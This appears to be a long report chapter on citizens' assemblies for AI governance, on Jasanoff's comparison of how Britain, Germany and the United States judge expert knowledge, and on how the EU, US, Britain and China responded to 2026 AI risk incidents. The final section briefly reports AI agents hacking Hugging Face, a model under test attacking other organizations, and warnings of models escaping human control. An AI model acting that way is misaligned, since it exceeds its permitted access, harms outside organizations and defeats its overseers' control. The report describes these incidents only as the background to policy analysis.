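A smaller Irish jury considered how hospitals and clinics should use AI. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that its 24 members, chosen to represent the population, met between September and December 2024 and asked for strong legislation and regulation. Because its subject was healthcare, the jury was a poor place to ask whether companies should build frontier models. The organizer, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry, cannot pass laws, so any effect depends on persuading legislators.

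Getting a government to hold a citizens' assembly on AI is evidently harder than recommending one. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has recommended a full assembly twice, first as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in its second (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Scotland, 99 people met for a day in spring 2026 to discuss AI policy, and the resulting report also called for a citizens' assembly (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

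### Stilgoe's case for assemblies

In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (2024), Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, welcomes experiments like Anthropic's but points out that the companies are interested in design, not regulation. They would like society to agree on a set of values they can align their systems to, but, he writes, "politics is rarely that neat".

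A company has good reason to ask the public how its chatbot should discuss religion, but much less reason to ask whether a regulator should make it wait six months before training its next model. A parliament could put the second question to a citizens' assembly, which could hear the company's opponents and report a divided vote if its members still disagreed.

The Swiss assembly gives Stilgoe some support. When participants could choose their own subjects, they wrote mostly about laws, jobs, education and public institutions, and hardly at all about how a chatbot should talk. The weakness of his remedy is that an assembly usually breaks up once it has reported. After they go home, 40 strangers are much easier to ignore than a trade union or political party, which can return the next year and ask why nothing has happened.

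Assemblies also work better for questions that take time and judgment. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests using them to set emergency limits in advance and review institutions' conduct afterwards. A good survey is a cheaper and more accurate way to find out how many people hold an opinion, and neither method replaces experts' predictions.

### Landemore's three tiers

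Landemore objects to relying on assemblies because they are slow. Given several years, she would hold them in as many countries as possible and finish with a global one. Since there may not be that much time, she proposes starting with something faster and improving it later.

AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, if anything, and what it should never be allowed to do. Within months, models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI that keeps regional differences visible. People would then debate the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could approve, amend or replace the text. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human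 Rights, which gained influence as governments and campaigners cited it.

Landemore admits several weaknesses. The people who answer might not represent humanity, so the first draft would have limited legitimacy. The outputs of the models summarizing their answers also reflect particular values. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any country surveyed. Outsiders would also struggle to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. Having several models debate would leave a better record, but a few companies would still control them all.

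On representation, she replies that many respected constitutions began with worse exclusions, such as that of women, and that later generations corrected them. This comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because women waited generations for that correction and she wants a fast consultation because there may be so little time. As with the GM questionnaires, a billion replies would not remove the bias if chatbot users differ from other people.

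The plan's great advantage is that it starts with the question "What do you want this technology to do for you, if anything?" People can answer "nothing", which they could not do in Collective Constitutional AI. But the companies would ask the question on their own platforms and could later soften the wording.

Landemore's next proposal is a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, that would set the pace of AI development. She makes it with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They think companies and countries would gain more from slowing down together than from racing, but only if each trusts the others to slow down. Evaluators who are hired by a company and use its own danger thresholds cannot give a rival government that assurance. An independent assembly would be more credible, though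 somebody would have to pay for it and choose its experts, and the US and Chinese governments would have to respect its conclusions.

Campaigners have suggested less centralized versions. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) is for partner organizations to hold local dialogues following a common plan and combine the results in a global report. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI, which published its proposals in 2026, wants to make such discussions a regular part of international AI governance. Participants could then use the results in their own towns even if the United Nations ignored them.

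### How participation fails

Timing is the simplest problem. British officials started planning large field trials of GM crops in 1998 but consulted the public in 2003, after companies had developed the crops.

A late consultation can also lend legitimacy to a decision officials have already made, because they can truthfully say they consulted the public. Participants in GM Nation suspected this was happening. It can happen without deception, if officials sincerely want to hear people's views but cannot change the decision.

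In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (October 2026) describe a subtler failure, which they call the "legibility trap". Institutions record public input in categories they have chosen beforehand, such as attendance figures or comments on privacy. A demand not to use the system at all usually fits none of these categories, so it goes unrecorded. Pandey and Saxena argue that even sincere, skilled organizers can fall into this trap. Their paper analyzes 22 documents about three American cases.

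Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six project meetings. Its records list staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge among the participants, but no families whom the algorithm would score. Researchers heard affected families object that the system treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. That objection does not appear in the county's records, which do include questions about whether the tool would share new data.

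Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. At a council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that a mostly Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. A councilman explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every possible tool. He thus treated her argument about race as one preference to weigh against another, and the council extended the contract. It later passed a law requiring hearings and a vote on new surveillance technology, but with an exception for urgent circumstances, which the police could define.

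Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a civilian privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to a power of refusal written into law beforehand, a commission independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and yearly reviews. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents the commission had requested.

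Pandey and Saxena identify a real problem, but their evidence is limited. They studied documents, which can show that an objection is missing from the record but not whether officials discussed it in private. For the Detroit meeting, they relied on a local radio station's report. They also chose the three cases to illustrate different versions of their theory, and they interpret even Oakland's difficulties as the trap appearing in a new place, which makes the theory hard to disprove. They do say they would change their minds if they saw a system that the public could hold to account through good consultation alone, without outside legal power. All three cases involve local government, so the lesson applies to AI companies only by analogy.

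Anthropic was able to use a vote on how Claude should speak because training a model requires statements about behavior. A demand for shorter working hours, or for no new model, would have been just as sincere, but the engineers could not have used it.

Software could make such filtering easier. AI simulations of citizens cost almost nothing to run, and simulated citizens will not complain afterwards that they were ignored. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a critique of using such simulations in place of citizens.

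Jasanoff warned in 2003 that participation is no remedy in itself, and timing was only part of her concern. She thought expert committees needed to be opened to the public, but that formal procedures would achieve little unless the culture of government changed too. An assembly that works through her four questions can still go wrong, but it is less likely to spend its time on minor issues such as a chatbot's tone.

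### Telling influence from show

An outsider can check much of this without attending any meetings, most easily by comparing dates. If a city signed its contract, or a company finished training its model, before the consultation began, participants could affect only later decisions. The organizer should admit that in the invitation.

The exact question matters as much, especially whether people could answer "no" or "not yet". It also helps to check the official report for objections that critics raised elsewhere, in their own leaflets or at public hearings. If the report includes all their minor objections but not their main one, the process has probably filtered the main one out.

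Sponsors should commit to how they will respond before they know the result. The British government promised to listen to GM Nation, which it could claim to have done whatever it decided. Sponsors should name the person who will answer each recommendation, set a date for the answers and promise to give reasons for every refusal. The organizers should also decide what would count as success before the process begins. GM Nation's evaluators received its list of objectives only after the first workshop.

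Participants need some power that the sponsor cannot easily withdraw. It could come from a law like Oakland's, a right to see documents, or money for their own experts. A company can offer a weaker version by letting an outside body choose the participants and publish the report without the company's approval.

The best evidence of influence is a decision that the sponsor would not otherwise have made. A company could show this by publishing its plans before and after the consultation and explaining the differences. If the plans are identical, participants may simply have agreed with the company, so the reasons it gives for rejecting proposals also matter. A sponsor can have good reasons to reject a popular proposal, for instance if it would expose a minority to more danger. Changes made because of the consultation should also remain after the next revision. The 1,000 Americans who helped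 to write principles for Claude in 2023 had real influence, but it was brief.

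## How Britain, Germany and the United States judge public knowledge

A consultation that works in one country may fail in another, because people in different countries expect different things of their experts and officials. Jasanoff calls these expectations a country's civic epistemology. Her fullest account is the 2005 book *Designs on Nature*, which compares how Britain, Germany and the United States dealt with biotechnology.

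### The same science, different rules

*Epistemic Subsidiarity* (Jasanoff, 2013) describes how research on chemicals in the 1980s found that rich democracies reached different conclusions about dangerous products. In the 1970s many people had expected their conclusions to be similar, since their officials relied on the same science and wanted to prevent the same injuries. American agencies, industries and campaigners fought over the evidence in public, which generally led to closer scrutiny of the science, and in many cases to earlier regulation, than in European countries where governments cooperated with the main interest groups.

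In the 1970s Americans seemed more worried than Europeans about nuclear power, chemicals and cancer, but by the 1990s Europeans were more worried about GM crops. A theory that either group is generally more cautious cannot explain both periods.

Jasanoff rejects several common explanations of the opposition to GM crops, including protectionism and public ignorance. European governments often supported GM imports, while the public resisted them. She also finds no persuasive evidence that people in one Western country knew much more than people in another. She cites American survey research from around 2001, when most consumers did not know that GM ingredients were common in staple foods. This evidence also slightly weakens her own case, because if most Americans didn't know they were eating GM food, their lack of protest does not show that regulators had persuaded them.

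Jasanoff's explanation is that countries turn knowledge into decisions in different ways. *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* (Jasanoff, 2011) separates two tasks that people often confuse, reaching agreement among scientists and then persuading the public. Persuasion is harder when accepting a finding means changing how one lives. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, yet politicians have not reached a similar consensus. People also judge whoever speaks for the science, and they learn from their culture what a trustworthy person looks like, so a sales pitch that charms customers in one country can seem dishonest in another.

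In *Sheila Jasanoff*, an interview published in French, Jasanoff and Joly (2019) describe civic epistemologies as the formal and informal rules for proving things in public. These might include a law that makes an agency publish its evidence, or an informal expectation that a government's chief scientist will have served the public for decades. The rules are path-dependent, meaning a country's earlier choices limit its later ones.

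### Six dimensions of comparison

*Designs on Nature* compares the three countries on six dimensions. Jasanoff sums up the American approach as contentious, the British as communitarian and the German as consensus-seeking.

| Dimension | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of public knowledge-making | Pluralist, interest-based | Embodied, service-based | Corporatist, institution-based |
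| Public accountability | Assumes distrust; legal | Assumes trust; relational | Assumes trust; role-based |
| Demonstration | Sociotechnical experiments | Empirical science | Expert rationality |
| Objectivity | Formal, numerical, reasoned | Consultative, negotiated | Negotiated, reasoned |
| Basis of expertise | Professional skills | Experience | Training, skills, experience |
| Visibility of expert bodies | Transparent | Variable | Nontransparent |

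A country's style of public knowledge-making is the way its government gathers facts, for example when it wants to convince people that a new pesticide is safe. In the United States, the manufacturer, farmworkers and environmental groups would each bring studies and experts, and the agency would establish the facts by weighing their competing claims. The German government would negotiate with recognized organizations such as unions and business associations, which is what "corporatist" means here. The British government would turn to people with a reputation for good judgment and public service. Jasanoff calls this style "embodied" because so much depends on the person.

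Accountability is about why people should believe the result. Americans start from distrust and rely on the law. Since the 1940s, federal agencies have had to publish proposed rules and accept comments on them, and opponents can sue. In Britain, trust depends more on relationships and a person's record of service. In Germany, it depends more on the role a person holds. A German union member has a reason to accept a committee's decision because the union has a representative on it, even if the member has never heard of that person.

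Demonstration is how a government shows that its claim is true. A sociotechnical experiment is a public test of whether a technology works in use, such as a rocket launch. British officials prefer evidence that people could, at least in principle, observe for themselves. Germans put more weight on thorough reasoning by qualified people. In *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, Jasanoff translates the German word *nachvollziehbar* as "transparently repeatable", meaning that an outsider should be able to follow the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. American administrative law has no equivalent, because it aims more at establishing the truth.

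The three countries differ in what makes a claim look objective, or unbiased. The STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, a report on one of Jasanoff's seminars, records her asking whether a society thinks an objective view comes from "somewhere, everywhere or nowhere". Americans tend to choose nowhere, and try to remove every interest from the science. A German committee that includes all the main interests comes closest to a view from everywhere. A British adviser whom officials trust because of a long career offers a view from somewhere.

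The basis of expertise is what qualifies someone to advise. An American toxicologist needs standing in the profession, while a British adviser gains more from experience of public affairs. Germans also want training and skill, preferably backed by an institution. Visibility is how much of the experts' work outsiders can see. American advisory committees usually have to meet in public, whereas German ones mostly deliberate in private. Private deliberation is compatible with the value Germans place on reasoning people can follow, because a committee can publish its reasons without opening its meetings.

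The dimensions also affect who can take part. American laws often give rights to "interested and affected parties", so someone might qualify by owning land near the sprayed fields. In other political cultures, people more often take part because they belong to a union, a professional society or another body with an established place in public life. All three governments accept expert risk assessment, but they differ in what they have to do before people will believe it.

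### A genetically modified crop in three countries

The dimensions are useful only if they explain something. A company might want to sell maize that survives a particular weedkiller when a rival has produced maize with the same property by ordinary breeding.

American policymakers decided early on that genetic modification as a process posed no new risks, so regulators had to assess only the products. On that view, regulators would ask much the same questions about both kinds of maize. European governments thought the process itself was uncertain enough to need more precautionary rules, so only the GM maize needed special permission.

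The American choice to focus on the product fits the country's way of judging knowledge. An agency that expects its opponents to sue has good reason to prefer questions about a product, because toxicologists can answer them with standard tests that produce numbers the agency can defend in court. Toxicologists have no such test for how a new way of making crops will affect farming over fifty years.

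According to Jasanoff, people in Britain were uncertain about risks to health and the environment and about how to govern those risks democratically. The government's reliance on field trials and their findings about farmland wildlife is a good example of empirical demonstration. The *GM Nation?* debate was a departure for officials who had usually consulted people they chose themselves.

Germans argued more about the law. Much of the public's skepticism concerned how far the state had a duty to set clear standards and what assurance it owed citizens. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 specified which scientific fields and which outside interests, such as unions and environmental protection, would have seats on the national biosafety committee. An American agency would more likely have chosen scientists for their professional standing and let the other interests submit comments.

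The way each country judges public knowledge explains the form of its dispute over GM organisms better than the result. Britain and Germany reasoned differently, yet both were much more cautious than the United States, partly because both had to follow the 1990 European directive on releasing GM organisms. Timing also mattered, because GM soybeans first reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Americans might have been equally suspicious of new food if they had just been through the same crisis.

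Embryo research is a good second test because the three countries line up differently on it than on GM crops. Britain has allowed licensed research on human embryos up to 14 days old since 1990, the year Germany banned such research. American politicians have mostly fought over whether the federal government should pay for embryo research, leaving private laboratories much freer. Ranking the countries from bold to cautious on GM crops would not have predicted these policies.

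Jasanoff's dimensions fit the embryo case fairly well. The British rule came from a committee led by a trusted individual, the philosopher Mary Warnock, and Germany drew a clear legal line. But many Germans would give the memory of Nazi medicine as a more direct reason for their ban. Such a memory could become part of a country's civic epistemology. It could also make people oppose embryo research whatever they think of experts.

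### The three bodies of expertise

Officials seldom ask scientists a question that one discipline can answer. To decide whether beef is safe, someone has to combine veterinary science, medicine and knowledge of what happens in slaughterhouses, and then judge what to do about the gaps. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) argues that the public therefore has to hold experts accountable for their judgment as well as their truthfulness. She says it should examine three "bodies": the body of knowledge that experts use, the experts themselves, and the committees and other institutions through which they give advice. Britain, Germany and the United States each concentrate on one and neglect the others.

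Americans concentrate on the body of knowledge. In August 2003 the White House's budget office proposed that outside scientists review the research behind major regulations, under its own supervision. It expected the plan to cover 200 or more draft documents a year. The first version treated scientists funded by regulatory agencies as possibly biased, but not those funded by industry. About two-thirds of the 187 written responses were critical. In April 2004 the office issued a milder version that removed the one-sided rule and gave agencies more freedom.

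The office justified its plan as a way to improve the quality of science. Jasanoff thinks this language hid a shift of power from the agencies to the White House, which would have taken control of the reviews. She had written to the office urging it to withdraw the plan. The revised version cited her research to support peer review but left out her conclusion that regulatory science is political by nature.

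British officials focus on the experts themselves, trusting them to see both what is true and what is good for the public. But a small group of able, honest people can share a blind spot. Jasanoff's example is mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, in effect asking people to trust him because he trusted the beef. The government estimated that the crisis would cost the public sector £3.7 billion by early 2002.

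Germans focus on who sits on the committee. They try to represent everyone with a legitimate interest, and often write the membership into law. Jasanoff compares this to drawing a complete map of reasonable opinion. But the membership can become outdated, and once a committee supposedly contains every reasonable view, people outside it have no obvious way to object. For example, a patient group formed after parliament fixed the list of seats might have no representative on the committee.

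The German part of the argument has the least support because she describes no particular German committee that went wrong. Still, people can use the distinction to examine any expert panel by asking what its members know, why they deserve trust, and who designed the panel and left others out.

Jasanoff wants people to think of experts as delegates who act for the public and whose assumptions it can always reopen. Experts would then answer to citizens as well as to other scientists. She does not describe a procedure for this. It would be hard to design one that let people challenge a committee's assumptions without letting a determined group block every decision.

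### Covid in 16 countries

*Comparative Covid Response* (Jasanoff, Hilgartner and colleagues, 2021) applies similar ideas to the pandemic in a much larger set of countries. It reports the interim results of a study that started in April 2020. Teams drawn from more than 60 researchers wrote case studies of 16 countries on five continents. They compared how governments found reliable knowledge, made public health decisions, dealt with the economic damage and won political support. The comparison was qualitative, so the researchers did not score countries to calculate which features went with lower death rates.

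They sorted the countries into three groups:

| Group | Main example | What happened there | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Taiwan | The government acted early, with broad public approval and no general lockdown | China, Singapore, South Korea |
| Consensus | Germany | Leaders and most of the public agreed on strict measures and on protecting jobs, at a high economic cost | Australia, Austria, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden |
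| Chaos | United States | Parties and levels of government fought over the threat and what to do about it | Brazil, India, Italy, the United Kingdom |

A junior health official in Taiwan read about the outbreak in Wuhan on Twitter on December 31, 2019, and the authorities began intercepting flights the same day. A year later Taiwan had recorded fewer than 800 cases of COVID-19 and seven deaths. The German government relied on familiar bodies, especially the Robert Koch Institute, its public health agency, and Germans argued relatively little about who the experts were. The United States had ranked first on a global index of epidemic readiness, but its record in the pandemic was among the worst.

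The researchers write that the Trump administration consulted experts throughout but chose among them for political reasons, rather than simply ignoring science. This matches the older picture of the United States as a country where every side brings its own specialists. Germany's reliance on established institutions also matches what Jasanoff wrote in 2005.

Britain is harder to fit into Jasanoff's table, which describes the British as assuming trust. In 2020 a group of scientists led by Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE to challenge the government's official advisers, known as SAGE. This could still count as British in style, because the group's authority came partly from a distinguished public servant. But if the British style includes both deference to official experts and revolt against them, it is hard to see what evidence could count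 against the description.

The three groups also differ from civic epistemologies. They reflect how much conflict there was over policy, and a country could have little conflict because its people trust their experts or because its government does not allow dissent. China shares a group with Taiwan, a democracy. Britain and the United States also share a group, although the table from *Designs on Nature* separates them on every dimension. Australia imposed strict lockdowns and Sweden refused to, but both count as consensus countries.

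The main result is also partly circular. The researchers conclude that control countries did best in the short term and chaos countries worst, if success means doing well in health, the economy and politics together. But they had classified countries as control for achieving a coherent response and a significant degree of control in most of those areas, and as chaos for extensive conflict in all of them. A country with good health results but bitter political conflict could not have been a complete success by this definition.

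The researchers warned that countries might change groups and that regions could differ from the nation as a whole. Four months later, Jasanoff and Hilgartner published an update, *A Stress Test for Politics* (2021), in Verfassungsblog. By then some countries seemed to have switched positions. Germany was in a third wave and had fallen behind the United States in vaccination, although its deaths per million remained much lower. Infections were rising fast in India after a quieter period. Jasanoff and Hilgartner kept the three groups as a description of the first year but criticized journalists for ranking countries by whatever they could measure that week.

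They put more weight on trust, and report a strong connection between trust in political institutions and trust in experts. They cite a March 2021 survey in which 82 percent of Democrats but only 41 percent of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to Americans' health. About 82 percent of each party called it a major threat to the economy. They suggest that people could see closed shops and lost jobs for themselves, but had to rely on experts to judge the danger to health. This is plausible, though Republicans may also have blamed the economic damage on lockdowns they already opposed.

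The study concludes that governments should reconsider how they combine scientific and political agreement. But it cannot show whether trust helped governments control the virus, early success helped them win trust, or both.

### Differences within countries

The most obvious objection to this approach is that people in the same country, such as a sheep farmer in Cumbria and a civil servant in London, can have very different ideas of what makes an expert believable. The Covid study put India in the chaos group but noted that the state of Kerala took a consensus approach. It put France in the consensus group, yet Didier Raoult, a member of France's own Covid committee, promoted the unproven drug hydroxychloroquine and won powerful support.

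According to the STEPS Centre report, Jasanoff stressed that she meant her comparison of Britain, Germany and the United States as a way of looking at how people make public knowledge, not as a way to label the countries. She left several questions open, including how many civic epistemologies exist, whether social movements and companies have their own, and how to deal with variation within a state.

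The answer describes her intentions fairly. She writes about institutions and habits, which people can change, and she never claims that an individual German must think in a German way. But readers can easily read a table with one column per country as a list of national characters. Her later work sometimes encourages this reading, as when the Verfassungsblog article calls ways of reasoning stable enough to serve as "defining elements of a nation's political culture".

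In the interview with Joly, Jasanoff criticizes Ulrich Beck for building a picture of reality that then works as if it were reality. The same could happen to her table if an official used it to decide that a respected professor is needed to persuade the British public and a lawsuit to persuade the American public. It is safer to use its six dimensions as questions about a particular dispute, and to let the answers differ between a ministry, a region and a campaign group.

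Jasanoff has a good reason for starting with nations. She points out that after some thirty years of climate negotiations, countries still have to act through their traditional political institutions, even though Beck expected risks that cross borders to weaken the nation-state. Courts, agencies and parliaments are mostly national, and they write many of the formal rules about evidence.

### Explaining the past and predicting the future

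A more serious problem is that the concept is better at explaining disputes afterward than at predicting them. After a dispute, a researcher can usually find something contentious about the American side and something orderly about the German one. It is particularly hard to explain why American regulators were ahead on chemicals in the 1970s but relaxed about GM crops in the 1990s. If the American way of judging knowledge stayed much the same, it cannot by itself account for the change.

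Jasanoff could reply that in a contest over evidence, campaigners with good data may force an agency to act early, while a company may delay it by demanding more proof. That is a sensible reply, but it means people can use civic epistemology to predict how a country will argue, not what it will decide.

Even that prediction would be valuable if researchers tested it properly. Before the next dispute, they could write down what they expect, for instance that Americans will sue, that Germans will argue about who sits on the committee, and that the British government will ask an eminent person to lead an inquiry. Someone who had not seen the predictions could then classify what happened. Still, with only three countries, which differ on almost all six dimensions, nobody could tell from the outcomes which dimension mattered. The 16 countries in the Covid study could have helped, but its researchers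 grouped them in another way.

### Industry, law and history

Explanations that compete with civic epistemology are often simpler. One, which Jasanoff discusses in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, is that climate skepticism has lasted in the United States because oil companies and other businesses paid scientists to spread doubt. She accepts that most of the dissenting scientists had well-documented ties to corporate interests, but asks why so many people found them credible anyway.

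Money and culture may work together, since a company that pays to create doubt gets more for its money in a country where each side is expected to bring its own experts. But companies may also have spent more in the United States because they had more to lose there, which a study of public reasoning alone would not reveal. For GM crops, one could compare how much seed companies, farmers and retailers stood to gain or lose in each country. European governments supported imports, so protectionism is unlikely to be the full explanation, but business interests may still have mattered.

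Legal tradition is hard to separate from civic epistemology because Jasanoff's definition includes formal rules. An American agency may produce numbers because the public respects them, or only because a judge will ask for them. If the concept covers laws, institutions and unwritten habits, almost any difference between countries will seem to confirm it.

One way to tell whether institutions or habit shape how people judge experts is to see what happens when a country changes its institutions. After the mad cow crisis, Britain abolished its agriculture ministry, created the Food Standards Agency and faced more calls to involve the public. If British people soon began to judge experts differently, institutions probably matter most, but if they kept looking for trustworthy individuals, the habit runs deeper. A little evidence for the habit comes from Jasanoff's seminar, where she noted that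 the British government had produced a code of practice on how to be a science adviser, a remedy that again focuses on the person.

### Whether countries can learn from one another

Comparing countries can help people notice what they take for granted, even if each way of judging knowledge suits only the country it developed in. An American who has only seen public hearings might assume that openness always builds trust, and the German case is a reason to doubt that. Countries can also adapt one another's methods, as long as they do not expect the same results.

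Jasanoff further argues that international rules should protect national differences in public reasoning, which she calls epistemic subsidiarity. Subsidiarity is the principle that governments should make decisions at the lowest level that can handle them, and she extends it to how countries establish facts. One of her examples is the European Union's coexistence policy, which lets GM and conventional farming continue side by side, provided one country's choice does not spoil another's.

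The comparison cannot show whether a country's way of judging knowledge is any good. *Knowing Things in Common* (2013), which sets Jasanoff's study beside the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, argues that a controversy can be a sign of failed democratic policy but also of epistemic failure, meaning that people may be fighting because their institutions are bad at finding things out. Britain's settled trust in its advisers did not protect it from mad cow disease. In early 2020 the authorities in Wuhan suppressed information about the coronavirus, and an official could defend that as a national style too. Jasanoff limits her principle to "legitimate" preferences, so people still have to decide which preferences are legitimate.

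## How different countries judge claims about AI risk

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model that Anthropic was testing attacked three other organizations. Governments reacted differently to the same undisputed facts. European officials demanded documents from both companies, California sued OpenAI, and the White House relied on voluntary promises. Jasanoff's six dimensions, which she drew from disputes over biotechnology, help compare these reactions with each other and with how Britain and China handle similar questions.

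| | Who produces the evidence | Who may challenge it | In what forum | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies, with checks by the Commission's AI Office | Officials, their expert panel, insiders, businesses that build on the model | Private talks, then formal proceedings | Announcements and the experts' names, but little of the evidence |
| United States | Companies, auditors they hire, and government lawyers | State attorneys general, federal agencies, injured users | Courts, agencies and company boards | Court filings, but not necessarily audits |
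| Britain | Government testers and companies | Mainly companies and other researchers | Private exchanges and published research | Selected test results |
| China | Companies and experts whom officials convene | Mainly officials | Filing and review inside the administration | Rules and selected enforcement cases |

### The European Union

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

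Companies still produce most of the evidence, and they have to tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Officials then discuss the risk assessment privately with the company. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice, with formal powers in reserve.

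Officials followed this order after the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Lawyers are already arguing about whether the Commission has any authority over the break-ins, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. That argument could take a long time, delaying any debate about how dangerous the models were.

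A panel of 60 scientists advises the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and members sign a confidentiality declaration and publish their interests. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control. A separate forum has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*.

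This resembles the German pattern of carefully balanced committees that deliberate in private. However, the Commission balanced the scientific panel by nationality and gender, not by interest, so no union or patients' group has a seat on it. Some members, including Wijk, Stix and Wisakanto, come from the small field that produces much of the research on AI risk. These three helped write the studies of the Hugging Face incident, internal deployment and probabilistic risk assessment discussed earlier.

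Outsiders have some ways to object. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool for AI systems that the Office supervises, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. A parent could complain about a chatbot that manipulates children, but would have no obvious way to dispute the risk assessment of the model it runs on.

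The Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety a few months before it gained its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

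### The United States

The American habit of contesting evidence in public has survived best in the courts. In the state lawsuits against OpenAI, each side can hire experts, demand the other's records and challenge the other's evidence before a judge. Federal officials are also demanding evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, demanded documents on incidents and safeguards. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

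The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it has to ask whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers. That is only part of judging whether a model is safe. A company that openly described its model as dangerous would be hard to accuse of deception.

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September fits the old pattern badly. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model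 safety’*).

Under this arrangement, a company pays an auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord resembles the negotiated settlements that Jasanoff found in Germany more than an open contest between experts, although unions were not invited to take part. It could still lead to a more traditional American fight, because the FTC has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception and might treat broken promises about safety the same way. The White House is also considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

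In the United States, the federal government and the states disagree about who should judge claims about AI risk. Nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states should not regulate model development.

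### Britain

Britain relies more on the government's own testing. It founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests advanced models, sometimes before release. It started without legal power to demand access, so it has depended on agreements with companies.

Both features fit Jasanoff's account of Britain. People can watch a model complete a hacking task for themselves, and the agreements depend on good relationships. But a company embarrassed by one published result might be less helpful the next time.

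The institute fits Jasanoff's account of Britain less well on who counts as an expert. Mary Warnock and Sir David King had long records of public service, whereas the institute's authority comes mostly from technical skill, and some of its senior researchers came from AI companies. Jasanoff associated professional skill with American experts. Britain may have changed, or very few distinguished public servants may know how to run the tests on AI.

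### China

In China, companies justify their AI systems to officials. According to the University of Turku account, they file their algorithms with the authorities, and regulators have acted against services that had not filed. Ten government departments also issued a trial guideline in April 2026 instructing AI organizations to set up ethics committees. Government departments organize a compulsory expert review of riskier work, including systems that can sway public opinion or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake.

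An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national law for the first time in January 2026. On November 3, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up further AI legislation and that China would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, November 2026, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*).

That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

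An American campaigner might spend years trying to get a court to accept a claim about AI risk. In China, once an essay in *Qiushi* makes the claim, officials can see that it is now respectable to take it seriously, without any public debate over the evidence. But the essay has no legal force, and it gives little idea of how the drafters of a law will define a dangerous model.

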